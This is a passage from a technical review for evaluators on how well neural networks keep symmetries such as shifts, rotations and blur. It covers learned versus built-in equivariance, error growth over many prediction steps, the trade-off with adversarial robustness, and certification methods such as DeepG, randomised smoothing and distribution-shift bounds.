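Gruver and colleagues compared 410 trained image classifiers. Among networks of similar accuracy, convolutional ones were no more equivariant under shifts than vision transformers, which have no built-in shift symmetry. Larger models and better training reduced equivariance error more than adding blurs did. The error was larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on two sets of medical images far from the training data. These increases were similar for convolutional networks and transformers.

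Azulay and Weiss found the same pattern within ImageNet. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of photographs that closely resembled training images, but it changed the label of the least typical photographs nearly 30% of the time, even though they prepared these images in the same way as the training data. If the invariance is learned, a low error on familiar images is therefore a poor guide to the error on unfamiliar ones.

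In a more direct comparison, Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary networks with rotated copies of handwritten digits, and ten networks with eight built-in rotations, 45 degrees apart. Both kinds exceeded 98% accuracy. On unfamiliar images, the networks with built-in rotations had more invariant internal representations, but the difference was small compared with the gap between either kind and an untrained network. The built-in equivariance was also inexact and decayed from layer to layer, which they tentatively attribute to interpolation.

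These results concern networks whose built-in symmetry is inexact, so they do not show that architecture is unimportant. Nothing in the architecture of these networks limits how large the error will be on a new kind of image. Azulay and Weiss's network without strides, whose symmetry was exact, stayed invariant on images unlike its training data. An evaluator who finds an error above rounding level should therefore treat the invariance as learned and measure it again for each new kind of input.

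### Averages of many networks

In one setting, augmentation provably produces exact symmetry, even on unfamiliar inputs. This happens when the outputs of all the networks that training could produce from random starting weights are averaged. Gerken and Kessel had shown that this average is equivariant for infinitely wide networks and finite groups. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves it for networks of ordinary width and any compact group, at every stage of training.

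The proof pairs each network with a twin whose weights have been transformed so that it treats a rotated image as the original treats the upright one. If the starting weights have a symmetric distribution, a network and its twin are equally likely at the start, and training on randomly rotated data keeps them equally likely. Averaging over all networks then cancels the difference between them. The architecture must also be able to represent the twin. A convolution whose filter covers an asymmetric set of pixels fails this condition, because the rotated filter would cover pixels outside that set.

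The theorem applies to the true average, not to any single network or finite collection. The experiment used 1,000 small networks, trained on digits with random quarter turns. Turning an image changed the label given by their average for about 1% of digits and 4% of CIFAR10 photographs, which were unlike anything in training. With asymmetric filters and ordinary starting weights, the figures were 3% and 11%. The paper leaves a bound on the error of a finite collection to future work. For quarter turns, a developer can get exact invariance by running one network on all four orientations and averaging the outputs, which takes four runs per image instead of 1,000.

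### How a small error grows

Equivariance errors add up when a system combines transformations. They can grow much faster when a world model predicts many steps ahead, because each step can magnify the error already in the representation and add new error. Theorem B of *Certified World Models* bounds the resulting difference in prediction error between an input and its transformed copy.

The bound depends on how much the model amplifies or shrinks small differences. Suppose the error starts at zero, and each step multiplies the existing error by a constant factor and adds a new error of 0.001.

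| Factor per step | After 1 step | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 1.02 | over 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

The error grows exponentially in the first row, grows linearly in the second and stays bounded in the third. In a real system, the error in the first row would level off once it was as large as the range of possible states. With a factor of 2 and a tolerance of 0.1, the model stays within tolerance for six steps. Reducing the fresh error tenfold, to 0.0001, extends this to only nine steps.

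*Certified World Models* also proves that errors can grow exponentially. In its construction, a single initial error of ε grows to exactly εe^(λT) after T steps, where e^λ is the growth factor per step. A numerical test with ε = 0.001 matched this formula almost perfectly. So if small differences grow, approximate symmetry alone cannot guarantee equal errors indefinitely. Rounding may cause the same problem even in an exactly equivariant design, because an error of 10⁻¹⁶ that doubles at every step exceeds 0.1 after 50 steps.

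An evaluator can estimate the factor by running the model from two slightly different starting states and recording how quickly the predictions separate. A model that passes a one-step test at 0.0001 might be acceptable for a planner that looks five steps ahead but not for one that looks 20 steps ahead, so the developer's claim has to include the number of steps.

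## Measure behaviour under transformations that were not encoded

An encoded symmetry guarantees nothing on most orbits that contain no training data, but a network may still perform well there. For example, a developer might claim that a network built for rotations also handles blur or noise better. Testing this claim requires comparing the network with another one.

Suppose a rotation-equivariant network correctly classifies 92% of sharp images and 72% of blurred ones, while an ordinary network correctly classifies 85% of sharp images and 65% of blurred ones. The equivariant network is more accurate on both, but blur lowers each network's accuracy by 20 percentage points, so these results don't suggest that its invariance extends to blur. To attribute a smaller drop in accuracy to the symmetry, the evaluator needs to compare the equivariant network with an ordinary one of the same size,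 trained on the same data and about as accurate on sharp images. The comparison also needs to include several training runs of each network and several strengths of blur.

Most research on this question concerns small adversarial perturbations. The attacker may change each pixel by up to ε and looks for the changes that do the most harm. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that raises the network's error fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each one. An attack can miss a harmful perturbation, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

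### Do symmetric layers resist small perturbations?

*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* gives the most favourable evidence. It takes ordinary image classifiers with 4 or 10 convolutional layers and replaces only the first layer with parallel branches. One branch is ordinary, one is equivariant under quarter turns, and some versions have a third that processes the image at several sizes. None of these networks was trained on adversarial examples. The table gives their accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

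| Branches in the first layer | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 2.49% | below 1% |
| Ordinary and scale | 21.34% | 1.38% |
| Ordinary and rotation | 24.72% | 3.81% |
| Ordinary, rotation and scale | 29.62% | 6.04% |

A 10-layer network that was equivariant throughout reached 65.0% accuracy on CIFAR10 at ε = 0.01 and 37.8% at ε = 0.05. Training an ordinary network on PGD examples, the standard defence, gave 67.0% and 42.1%.

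These gains are large, but the experiments do not show that symmetry caused them, because no comparison network replaces the symmetric branch with a second ordinary one. The extra features might have helped whether or not they were symmetric. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the layers were combined. When the 10-layer networks used the same kinds of layer in sequence, or combined the branches with learned weights, accuracy at the larger limits fell below 15% under FGSM and almost to zero under PGD.

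The attacks may also have been too weak. At ε = 0.10, the fully equivariant network scored 44.9% under FGSM but only 12.5% under PGD, so reporting only FGSM, a one-step attack, would have overstated its robustness more than threefold. The paper does not state how many steps its PGD attack took, and it reports no stronger attack. An evaluator should add steps and random starting points until accuracy stops falling. An attack that uses only the network's outputs is also worth trying, since some networks resist PGD only because their gradients point in directions that don't help the attacker.

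The paper's theory does not predict the gains either. According to the theory, equivariance steadies the network's gradients along an orbit, but the proof includes the caveat that off the orbit "the equivariant structure offers no constraint on the variation of the gradient". The rotation layers encode only quarter turns, so a photograph's orbit is four separate images. No small perturbation can turn one of these images into another, so equivariance did not constrain how the gradient varied under any perturbation in these experiments.

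A further test used CIFAR-10C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and pixelation, to the CIFAR-10 test images. After an attack with ε = 0.01 on the corrupted images, average accuracy was 7.3% for the ordinary network, 13.6% with a rotation branch and 3.0% with both rotation and scale branches. The network with both branches had been the most robust on uncorrupted images. At ε = 0.04, all three scored below 1%. Because every image was both corrupted and attacked, these figures do not measure the effect of corruption alone.

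Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that built-in rotation equivariance gave no significant gain against pixel attacks. FGSM and DeepFool fooled almost every network completely, with or without it. This is limited counter-evidence, because DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer and so nearly always succeeds. The size of that perturbation would be a more useful measure.

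They also tried rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The table gives the share of these transformed copies that a network got wrong even though it had got the original right.

| Dataset and built-in rotations | Small rotations | Shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, none | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Handwritten digits, quarter turns and flips | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Handwritten digits, every angle | 4.8% | 17.6% |
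| CIFAR10, none | 77.9% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR10, quarter turns and flips | 52.1% | 66.5% |
| ImageNet, none | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet, rotating filters | 5.4% | 4.3% |

The digit network designed for rotations of every angle did worst under small rotations, the only change in the table that its design was supposed to cover. On ImageNet, performance improved under rotations but fell under shifts. A third attack, which bends the image locally, succeeded against 93% of digits with the ordinary network and about 80% with the other two. On CIFAR10, it succeeded 83% of the time both with and without built-in rotations.

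The large CIFAR10 gain, apparently the best evidence in the table, may be an artefact. The ordinary network misclassified only 8.9% of the original photographs, yet shifts of at most 3 pixels fooled it 88.8% of the time. Only birds nearly always kept their label. Dumont and colleagues conclude that the network had learned almost invariant features for birds. But a network that answered "bird" to nearly every transformed image would produce the same pattern, losing about 90% of answers overall and almost none on birds. This could happen if the test prepared the transformed images differently from the originals. An evaluator can check by running images through the transformation code with an angle and shift of zero, which should leave every answer unchanged.

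### How shift invariance can make a network fragile

*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) argues that an encoded symmetry can make a network less robust to other changes. In its simplest example, each image is grey (value 0) except for one pixel, white (1) in the first class and black (−1) in the second. If the image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and the coloured pixel is always in the same place, a classifier can look at that pixel alone, and an attacker has to change it by 1 to reach the decision boundary.

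A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold. If it must now give the same answer wherever the dot is, it can do no better than weight every pixel equally. The sum is then 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one. The attacker can reduce the sum for a white dot to 0 by darkening every pixel by 1/784, which nobody would notice. This change has length √(784 × (1/784)²) = 1/28, or about 0.036. In an image with d pixels the length is 1/√d, so the classifier is easier to fool on larger images.

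Real networks are not linear, but Singla and colleagues prove that a type of infinitely wide convolutional network that averages over all positions has the same boundary in this example. Trained networks of ordinary width behaved nearly the same way.

Shift invariance alone does not force such a large loss. Consider another exactly shift-invariant classifier, which adds the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and answers "white" if the total is positive. Fooling it takes a change of length √0.5 = 0.71, whatever the size of the image, such as dimming the white dot to 0.5 and darkening another pixel to −0.5. No shift-invariant classifier can do better for both classes, because a white dot and a black dot in different places are only √2 = 1.41 apart. Shift invariance therefore makes a fall from 1 to 0.71 unavoidable, but the further fall to 0.036 comes from the function that training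 found.

Their cleanest experiment on real data used handwritten digits. They trained networks that differed only in how far the filters wrapped around the edge of the image. A random shift left the predicted label unchanged 18% of the time with no wrapping and 98% of the time with the most wrapping. The networks that tolerated shifts better were less robust to PGD attacks.

Singla and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, gave two shifted copies of an image the same label 78% of the time, while the other convolutional networks did so more than 85% of the time. AlexNet was also the most robust of these networks, but they differ in many other ways. The PGD attack in the digit experiments took only 10 steps from one random start, so stronger attacks might change the size of the differences.

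They then found data for which the effect reverses. Each class consisted of 50 signals, each a list of 2,000 numbers. The table gives the average length of the perturbations that changed the answer.

| Signals in each class | Ordinary network | Shift-invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at right angles to each other | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Sine and cosine waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

The difference arises because shifting a random signal produces thousands of new signals in new directions, all of which the classifier must keep apart from the other class. A shifted sine wave, by contrast, is still a combination of the sine and cosine waves of that frequency, which were already in the class. In a third dataset, the researchers widened the gap between the classes directly, and the ordinary network became more robust however many signals each class contained. They tentatively conclude that shift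 invariance does harm when it narrows this gap. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the architecture whether shift invariance will help or harm robustness, and has to measure the effect on data like those in use.

### Training for rotations against training for perturbations

A similar conflict arises when the invariance is learned. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues trained image classifiers on random rotations and widened the range in steps from 0 to 180 degrees either way. As the range widened, the networks' labels changed less often under rotation but more often under PGD attacks. Conversely, training on larger adversarial perturbations made networks more robust to PGD but less tolerant of rotations and shifts. They report these trends on four image datasets and with several PGD settings.

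Their tests included networks with built-in rotations, but these too relied on augmentation to handle random angles. The results therefore show what happens as a network learns more invariance, but an exactly invariant architecture might behave differently. Schuchardt and Günnemann similarly criticise two earlier studies of this trade-off for not testing models that are invariant by design.

Kamath and colleagues also prove that the conflict is unavoidable for some tasks. In their construction, the input contains one reliable clue, which matches the correct answer with probability p, and many faint ones. With 10,000 faint clues, each averages only 0.02 in the direction of the correct answer, with noise of standard deviation 1, but together they give the correct answer about 98% of the time. An attacker who moves every faint clue by 0.04 reverses these averages and leaves the reliable clue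 intact, while a shift rearranges the faint clues.

Suppose p is 0.7. A classifier that uses only the reliable clue is right 70% of the time, both on shifted inputs and under attack. According to the theorem, a classifier that is right on at least 95% of randomly shifted inputs can be right on at most 1 − 0.3 × 0.95/0.7 = 59% under attack, because it has to use the faint clues. The experiments suggest that photographs resemble this construction to some extent.

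Training for one property and then the other did not help because the network lost the first while learning the second. The network balanced the two better when it was trained on images that were randomly rotated or shifted and then perturbed, with both changes made gradually harder. A developer should therefore measure both properties on the same trained weights. Rotation results from one version and perturbation results from another do not show that any single version has both properties.

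### Missing points and stretched bonds

A network that is exactly rotation-invariant can still make serious errors on three-dimensional data. For example, a laser scanner records an object as a cloud of points, but noise moves the points, obstacles hide some of them, and the cloud gets sparser with distance.

Suppose a system canonicalises each flat object by rotating its farthest point from the origin onto the positive horizontal axis. An object with points at (1, 0) and (0, 0.99) is already in the standard pose. If noise moves the second point to (0, 1.01), that point becomes the farthest, and the system rotates the object 90 degrees clockwise. The main network now receives points at (1.01, 0) and (0, −1). The step that guarantees the invariance has turned noise of 0.02 into a change of almost 2 in one of the network's inputs.

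Randomly thinned point clouds and partly hidden objects also need separate tests. Suppose a network subtracts the mean position of the points it receives, and its input is a rod of 1,000 points evenly spaced from −1 to 1. If the scanner loses a random half of the points, the mean typically moves by about 0.02. If an obstacle hides the right half of the rod, the mean moves by 0.5, so the subtraction shifts every remaining point by 0.5 relative to its position in the full scan. A good result on thinned clouds is therefore weak evidence that the network can handle partly hidden objects.

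Models of the forces between atoms have the same limitation. Suppose the true force between two bonded atoms is 16(1 − e^(−2x))e^(−2x), where x is the stretch as a fraction of the bond's resting length. This is an instance of the Morse formula, a standard approximation for chemical bonds. A model trained only on tiny vibrations could learn the force of an ordinary spring, 32x. At a stretch of 0.01, the two forces differ by 3%. At a stretch of 1, where the bond has nearly broken, the true force is 1.9 and the model predicts 32.

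An exactly equivariant model's prediction is about 17 times too high at every orientation, so testing more orientations would not reveal the problem. The evaluator has to test longer bonds, and any new elements or kinds of bond that the model will be used on, because rotating the training molecules cannot produce them.

### Assuming more invariances than the data show

Some researchers try to widen the invariance itself. Mouli and Ribeiro (2021), in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, point out that if the training data contain the sequence (A, B) with some label but never (B, A), they do not determine the label of (B, A), however many examples there are. In their method, the developer lists groups of transformations, such as quarter turns, vertical flips and swaps of the colour channels, and the network must be invariant to every group unless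 the training data contradict that invariance. Data with both 6s and 9s, for instance, contradict invariance to half turns.

The rule depends on Mouli and Ribeiro's assumption that people collecting data vary whatever affects the answer and do not bother to vary the rest. Under this assumption, a dataset of only upright photographs is evidence that orientation does not affect the answer.

The assumption can fail badly in safety work. For example, footage for the collapsed-worker alarm may contain no collapses because they are rare, and the rule would then wrongly impose rotation invariance. The evaluator has to ask why the transformed examples are missing before accepting an invariance by default.

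Mouli and Ribeiro also prove that the network may need more invariance than the developer expects. Suppose flipping an object vertically never changes the answer but a quarter turn can. Flipping the object vertically before a quarter turn has the same effect as flipping it horizontally afterwards, because the turn also rotates the axis of the flip. Invariance to vertical flips of the final image is therefore not enough. Adding invariance to horizontal flips creates a new problem, since the two flips together make a half turn, which may matter. Mouli and Ribeiro give a condition under which ordinary invariance is safe to use. Their theory covers finite groups of linear transformations that the developer has listed, so it does not apply to blur or to a change that nobody thought of.

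### Learning a transformation from examples

Another approach is to learn how a transformation acts. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny placed handwritten digits on random chequered backgrounds and rotated them in steps of 36 degrees. The training images covered only five of the ten possible angles, from −72 to 72 degrees. An encoder turned each image into 70 numbers, and the network learned a matrix, called an operator, that represents one step of rotation. Applying its inverse the right number of times should return any digit to its standard pose. When the angle is unknown, the system tries every number of steps and keeps the one whose result best matches stored reference examples.

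| Network | Angles seen in training | Other angles |
|---|---|---|
| No operator | 74–79% | 25–32% |
| Learned operator, angle supplied | 96% | 95–96% |
| Learned operator, angle inferred | 85–89% | 86–87% |

The system extrapolated without needing a mathematical description of rotation in advance. Most of the remaining loss comes from estimating the angle, and the result depends on how many reference examples the system has.

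Shifts were harder. In Dinh and Deny's table, the learned operator's accuracy with an unknown horizontal shift falls from 92–94% within the training range to 72% at the largest shift. Supplying the true shift raises the 72% only to 84%. Dinh and Deny nonetheless describe accuracy as above 90% even far outside the training range.

They also trained on horizontal and vertical shifts separately, then tested on the two combined. Each direction has 14 possible shifts, which makes 196 pairs, so training on one direction at a time takes much less data. Accuracy stayed high for most unseen pairs, although the system was given the true shifts at test time.

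Tonnaer's results were less hopeful. Representations that keep different factors of an image separate generalised poorly to unseen combinations of those factors, even when they captured each transformation well on the data they had seen. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different outputs. Some of Tonnaer's models encoded an unseen combination fairly well but could not turn the code back into a correct image, whereas the digit classifier never had to produce an image. An evaluator should therefore test the output that the system will use.

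Dinh and Deny acknowledge that nobody has yet shown such operators working outside the training range on large, complex datasets. A single linear layer was enough for their simple shifts and rotations, but it is unclear which layer should contain the operator for more complicated transformations, such as turning a solid object in depth.

### Overlap, training data or chance

When a network does better than expected under an unencoded transformation, the likely explanations support different claims.

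**Overlap.** The new transformation may consist partly of encoded or learned ones. This explains why the rotation operator succeeded, because every angle in the test was a multiple of the 36-degree step it had learned. It also gives a reason to expect success at other angles, but not under blur. The evaluator can check for overlap by measuring whether the changed input is closer to the original's orbit than to the original itself. When quarter turns are encoded, an image rotated by up to 10 degrees is normally no closer to the orbit, so overlap cannot explain why networks with built-in quarter turns resisted small rotations in Dumont and colleagues' tests.

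Both results depended on the training data as well as the architecture. The same symmetry helped with waves but did harm with random signals, and training on a wider range of rotations lowered resistance to PGD. The evaluator can retrain the symmetric and ordinary networks on the same altered data and check whether the gap between them remains. If it disappears, the developer has to specify both the data and the architecture in the claim.

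An apparent gain may come from chance or from a side effect of the design. Networks trained from different random starting weights differ, so a gain in one run may not recur. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* reports five runs per network in its main comparisons, with a typical spread of less than one percentage point. Random variation of that size cannot account for a rise from 2% to 30%, but the additional branch still might. Testing many transformations also makes chance gains more likely. If an evaluator tests 20 families of transformations on which symmetry has no effect, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one apparent gain is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%, assuming the tests are independent.

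The evaluator should therefore choose the transformation families before seeing any results, and check any surprising gain by repeating the test with new training runs and new images. Even if the gain recurs and no overlap explains it, it is evidence only about that family at the strengths tested, so the other families still need to be tested.

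## Certify the remaining transformations one family at a time

Testing a rotated scan at every whole degree proves nothing about the angles in between. A certificate can cover every angle in a range, even if the architecture has no built-in rotation invariance. But most certification methods work on one input at a time, whereas built-in invariance covers every input. These methods also need a mathematical description of the change, so the evaluator has to choose a transformation family and a range before starting.

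### Enclose every rotated image

Rotating an image through a range of angles produces infinitely many images. Linear relaxation encloses them all in a simpler set, then works out what the network could output for anything in that set. DeepG, a method from 2019, encloses each pixel's brightness between two straight lines, one below it at every angle in the range and one above. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) explains DeepG's steps and presents a faster version called Super-DeepG.

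Suppose that as an image turns from 0 to 1 degree, the brightness of one pixel equals the square of the angle t. The lower line comes from three steps:

1. Sample a few angles and fit a line. At 0, 0.5 and 1 degree the brightness is 0, 0.25 and 1. Of all the lines that never rise above these samples, the method picks one with the smallest average gap, such as 1.5t − 0.5.
2. Bound how fast the gap can change. The line isn't valid yet, because at 0.75 degrees it gives 0.625 and the true brightness is only 0.5625. The gap between brightness and line changes by at most 1.5 per degree.
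3. Lower the line. Split the degree into 10 equal parts and calculate the gap at each midpoint. The smallest is −0.0625. No angle is more than 0.05 degrees from a midpoint, so the gap can fall by at most another 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. Lowering the line by 0.1375 therefore makes it valid at every angle. With 100 parts, lowering it by 0.07 is enough.

The upper line comes from the same steps in reverse. A verifier then carries the bounds through the network layer by layer. It certifies the image if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

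Sloping lines work better than fixed limits because they capture how pixels change together. If two pixels both have brightness t and the network subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. A verifier that uses only the limits 0 and 1 for each pixel can conclude only that the difference lies between −1 and 1.

Lines still fit badly over a wide range, so these methods split the range into pieces and certify each piece separately. The table gives results for the first 100 test images of each dataset, with running times per image.

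| Images and rotation | Size of piece | Correct unrotated | Certified | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, up to 30° either way | 6° | 98% | 86% | 48 s | 1.1 s |
| Digits, up to 30° either way | 1° | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.4 s |
| CIFAR10, up to 10° either way | 1° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.6 s |

Super-DeepG replaces DeepG's step-by-step searches with fixed formulas that a graphics processor can apply to all pixels at once. Part of its speed-up comes from the hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

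Twelve digits failed certification with six-degree pieces but passed with one-degree pieces, although the network and the rotations were the same. So a failure to certify doesn't show that any rotation changes the answer. A tighter enclosure can also help. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) bounds each pixel with several line segments instead of one. With six-degree pieces, this method certified 91% of the digits but took 28 seconds per image.

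The certified rate also depends on how the developer trained the network. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presents a verifier fast enough to use during training. On a CIFAR10 network trained with it, this verifier and Super-DeepG both certified about 63% of images, in roughly a second each. On the network in the last row of the table, trained without it, the verifier never certified more than 23%.

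Linear relaxation requires the network's weights and an exact formula for the transformation, including how the software interpolates between pixels. Its guarantee is certain rather than statistical, but becomes harder to obtain as images and networks grow. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, for a network with no special training for rotation.

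The proof also covers only images rotated by software, which lack the new scenery that a tilted camera would bring into view. This matters because Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that find the runway during landing. Super-DeepG so far handles only classification, and they name object detection as the next step.

### Vote over noisy copies

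Randomised smoothing needs no access to the weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, run a network on many noisy copies of an image and return the most common answer. The procedure is:

1. Choose a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the random number added to each pixel value, and train the network on images with this noise.
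2. Run the network on 100 noisy copies to guess the winning answer.
3. Run it on 100,000 more and calculate a lower confidence bound p on the probability of that answer.
4. If p is at most ½, abstain. Otherwise, certify that no change to the image of length less than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64.

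The reason is that the noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and changing the image moves the whole cloud. If 90% of the cloud gets answer A, the worst case is that the other 10% lies behind a flat boundary 0.64 away, directly in the path of the change. Moving the image 0.3 towards that boundary leaves 75% of the cloud on A's side, and moving it 0.64 leaves half. Every other arrangement leaves at least as much, so A still wins for any change smaller than 0.64. We can't prove a larger radius from p alone, because the network might have this boundary.

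The proof assumes nothing about the network or the image, so it also holds for an image unlike the training data. The guarantee is statistical, with a 0.1% chance in these experiments of certifying too large a radius. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Large radii require many votes, because even if all 100,000 votes are for the same class, p is only 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ.

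More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a classifier with σ = 0.25 was 67% accurate, and 49% of images were both correctly classified and certified at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, and 12% were certified at radius 3.

The certificate covers only the vote, so the developer has to deploy the vote instead of the original network. With 100 copies, each ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An evaluator should measure accuracy and abstentions on this system, because test results for the original network do not apply to it.

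Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of many everyday changes to an image. If an image is black except for one white dot, moving the dot by one pixel changes the image by √2 ≈ 1.41, more than twice the certified radius of 0.64. Where shifts or rotations are built into the network, the orbit-based method described earlier extends the certified region, but a blur is still a large change in pixel distance.

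### Vote over transformed copies

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) replaces the pixel noise with random transformations. To certify against changes in brightness, the system votes over randomly brightened and darkened copies of the image. Adding 0.1 to every pixel and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3, so changing the brightness by b shifts the noise by b. The radius formula then applies to b. With noise of 0.3 and p = 0.9, the certificate covers every brightness change of less than 0.38. In a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of that size is a pixel distance of nearly 150.

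The formula works only if repeated transformations combine exactly. Brightness changes don't if the software cuts off pixel values above 1. Raising a value of 0.9 by 0.3 then gives 1, and lowering the result by 0.3 gives 0.7 rather than the original 0.9. The evaluator therefore has to check how the real system processes images.

Gaussian blurs also combine exactly, because their squared radii add. A blur of squared radius 4 followed by one of squared radius 5 equals a single blur of squared radius 9. Since blurring can only increase the radius, the noise can be one-sided. Exponential noise with mean m gives a certified range of m × ln(1/(2(1 − p))), which is 1.61m when p = 0.9. The normal formula gives 1.28m for noise of the same spread.

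Rotation is harder to certify because rotating a photograph by 15 degrees twice does not give quite the same image as rotating it by 30 degrees once. The software interpolates each time. If an attacker rotates the image first, the system votes over twice-rotated images that were not part of the original vote, so the original count does not limit the new one.

Li and colleagues get around this by going back to pixel noise and covering the range with overlapping certified regions:

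1. Choose a set of angles across the range and rotate the image to each.
2. Find the certified radius at each angle. The winning answer must be the same at all of them.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest sampled one.
4. Certify the range if this limit is below the smallest radius.

Suppose one degree of rotation changes an image by at most 2, and every certified radius is at least 0.64. With angles half a degree apart, every intermediate image is within 0.5 of a sampled one, so it falls inside a certified region. A range of 30 degrees either way needs 121 angles. At 10,000 noisy copies each, that is up to 1.21 million runs for one photograph, though stopping early when the result is clear avoids most of these. The evaluator should also check that the stated confidence applies to all the angles together. If each of the 121 certificates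 has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 12%.

The next table compares certified accuracy with accuracy under the strongest attacks Li and colleagues tried, which search the range for the most harmful setting.

| Images and transformation | TSS, certified | TSS, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, blur up to squared radius 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
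| CIFAR10, rotation up to 30° either way | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, rotation up to 30° either way | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| ImageNet, rescaling by up to 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For blur, the certified system is far better by any measure. For rescaling on ImageNet, the ordinary network did better under attack, so the developer gave up accuracy to get a proof. The ordinary network's 49.8% is only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, because the attacks may have missed harmful scale factors. But the scale factor is a single number, so a fine search would probably find most of the harmful values. An evaluator could reasonably prefer the ordinary network for rescaling unless the application requires a proof.

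### Combinations need their own certificates

Certificates for separate families do not combine the way encoded transformations do. One certificate may cover a photograph rotated by any angle up to 10 degrees, and another may cover the same photograph with its brightness changed by up to 10%, but neither covers the photograph when it is both rotated and brightened.

Li and colleagues also certify some combinations directly. On CIFAR10, the certified rate was 70.6% for rotations of up to 10 degrees and 70.2% when brightness could vary by 10% as well. Allowing an additional pixel change of length 0.05 reduced the rate to 64.2%.

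Adding brightness takes little extra computation because it has an exact formula. If both families need sampling, their sample counts multiply, so 121 angles and 100 scale factors would require 12,100 settings for each image. An evaluator therefore can't certify every combination of many families and has to choose families that are likely to occur together.

### Bound the error on a shifted distribution

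Some shifts have no convenient parameter. For example, a new hospital may have different patients as well as a different scanner. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds the average error on every distribution within a given Hellinger distance of the original one. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no inputs in common.

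To calculate it, multiply each kind of input's share in one distribution by its share in the other, take the square root, and add the results. This sum is the overlap c, and the distance is √(1 − c). Suppose 90% of the original scans come from adults and 10% from children, while a new hospital has equal numbers of each. If nothing else differs, the overlap is √(0.9 × 0.5) + √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.894, and the distance is 0.32.

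If the error rate on the original distribution is ε, Weber and colleagues' bound on the new error rate simplifies to

[√ε × c + √((1 − ε)(1 − c²))]²,

as long as c is at least √ε. For an original error of 5%, this gives:

| Hellinger distance | Highest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 24% |
| 0.32 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 66% |

The 40% bound is valid for the new hospital but pessimistic. In the worst case, all the original errors were on children's scans. The network would then get half of the children's scans wrong, and the new error rate would be 25%. The bound is higher because it also covers every other shift of the same size. If the evaluator knows the error rate for each group and only the mix of groups has changed, it is better to calculate the new error rate directly.

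In other cases the bound is exact. Weber and colleagues trained a classifier on digits whose colour indicated the label, then reversed the colours. If 10% of the digits have reversed colours, the overlap with the training distribution is √0.9. For a classifier with no errors on the original digits, the error bound is 1 − 0.9 = 10%. A classifier that relies entirely on colour gets exactly 10% wrong.

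The method needs only labelled examples from the original distribution and a loss with a known maximum. It takes little more work than an ordinary test. Weber and colleagues applied it to large ImageNet classifiers at 99% confidence.

The distance is hard to know in deployment. If only the proportions of the classes change, the evaluator can calculate it from those proportions. For images, Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating it from data is largely an open problem. Two samples of photographs rarely contain the same image, so counting shared images would find no overlap even if both samples came from the same camera. The evaluator also can't tell from unlabelled photographs whether the correct answers have changed.

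It is easier to show that a claimed distance is too small. The evaluator can train a classifier to guess which source an input came from, much as Lawrence and colleagues did to test a dataset for symmetry. Suppose the classifier is right on 80% of held-out inputs, with half the inputs drawn from each source. Ignoring sampling error, the probability of some set of inputs then differs between the two sources by at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The overlap is therefore at most √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 and the distance at least 0.45, so a developer who claimed 0.1 would be wrong. A score near 50% would not prove the claim, just as it would not prove symmetry in Lawrence and colleagues' test.

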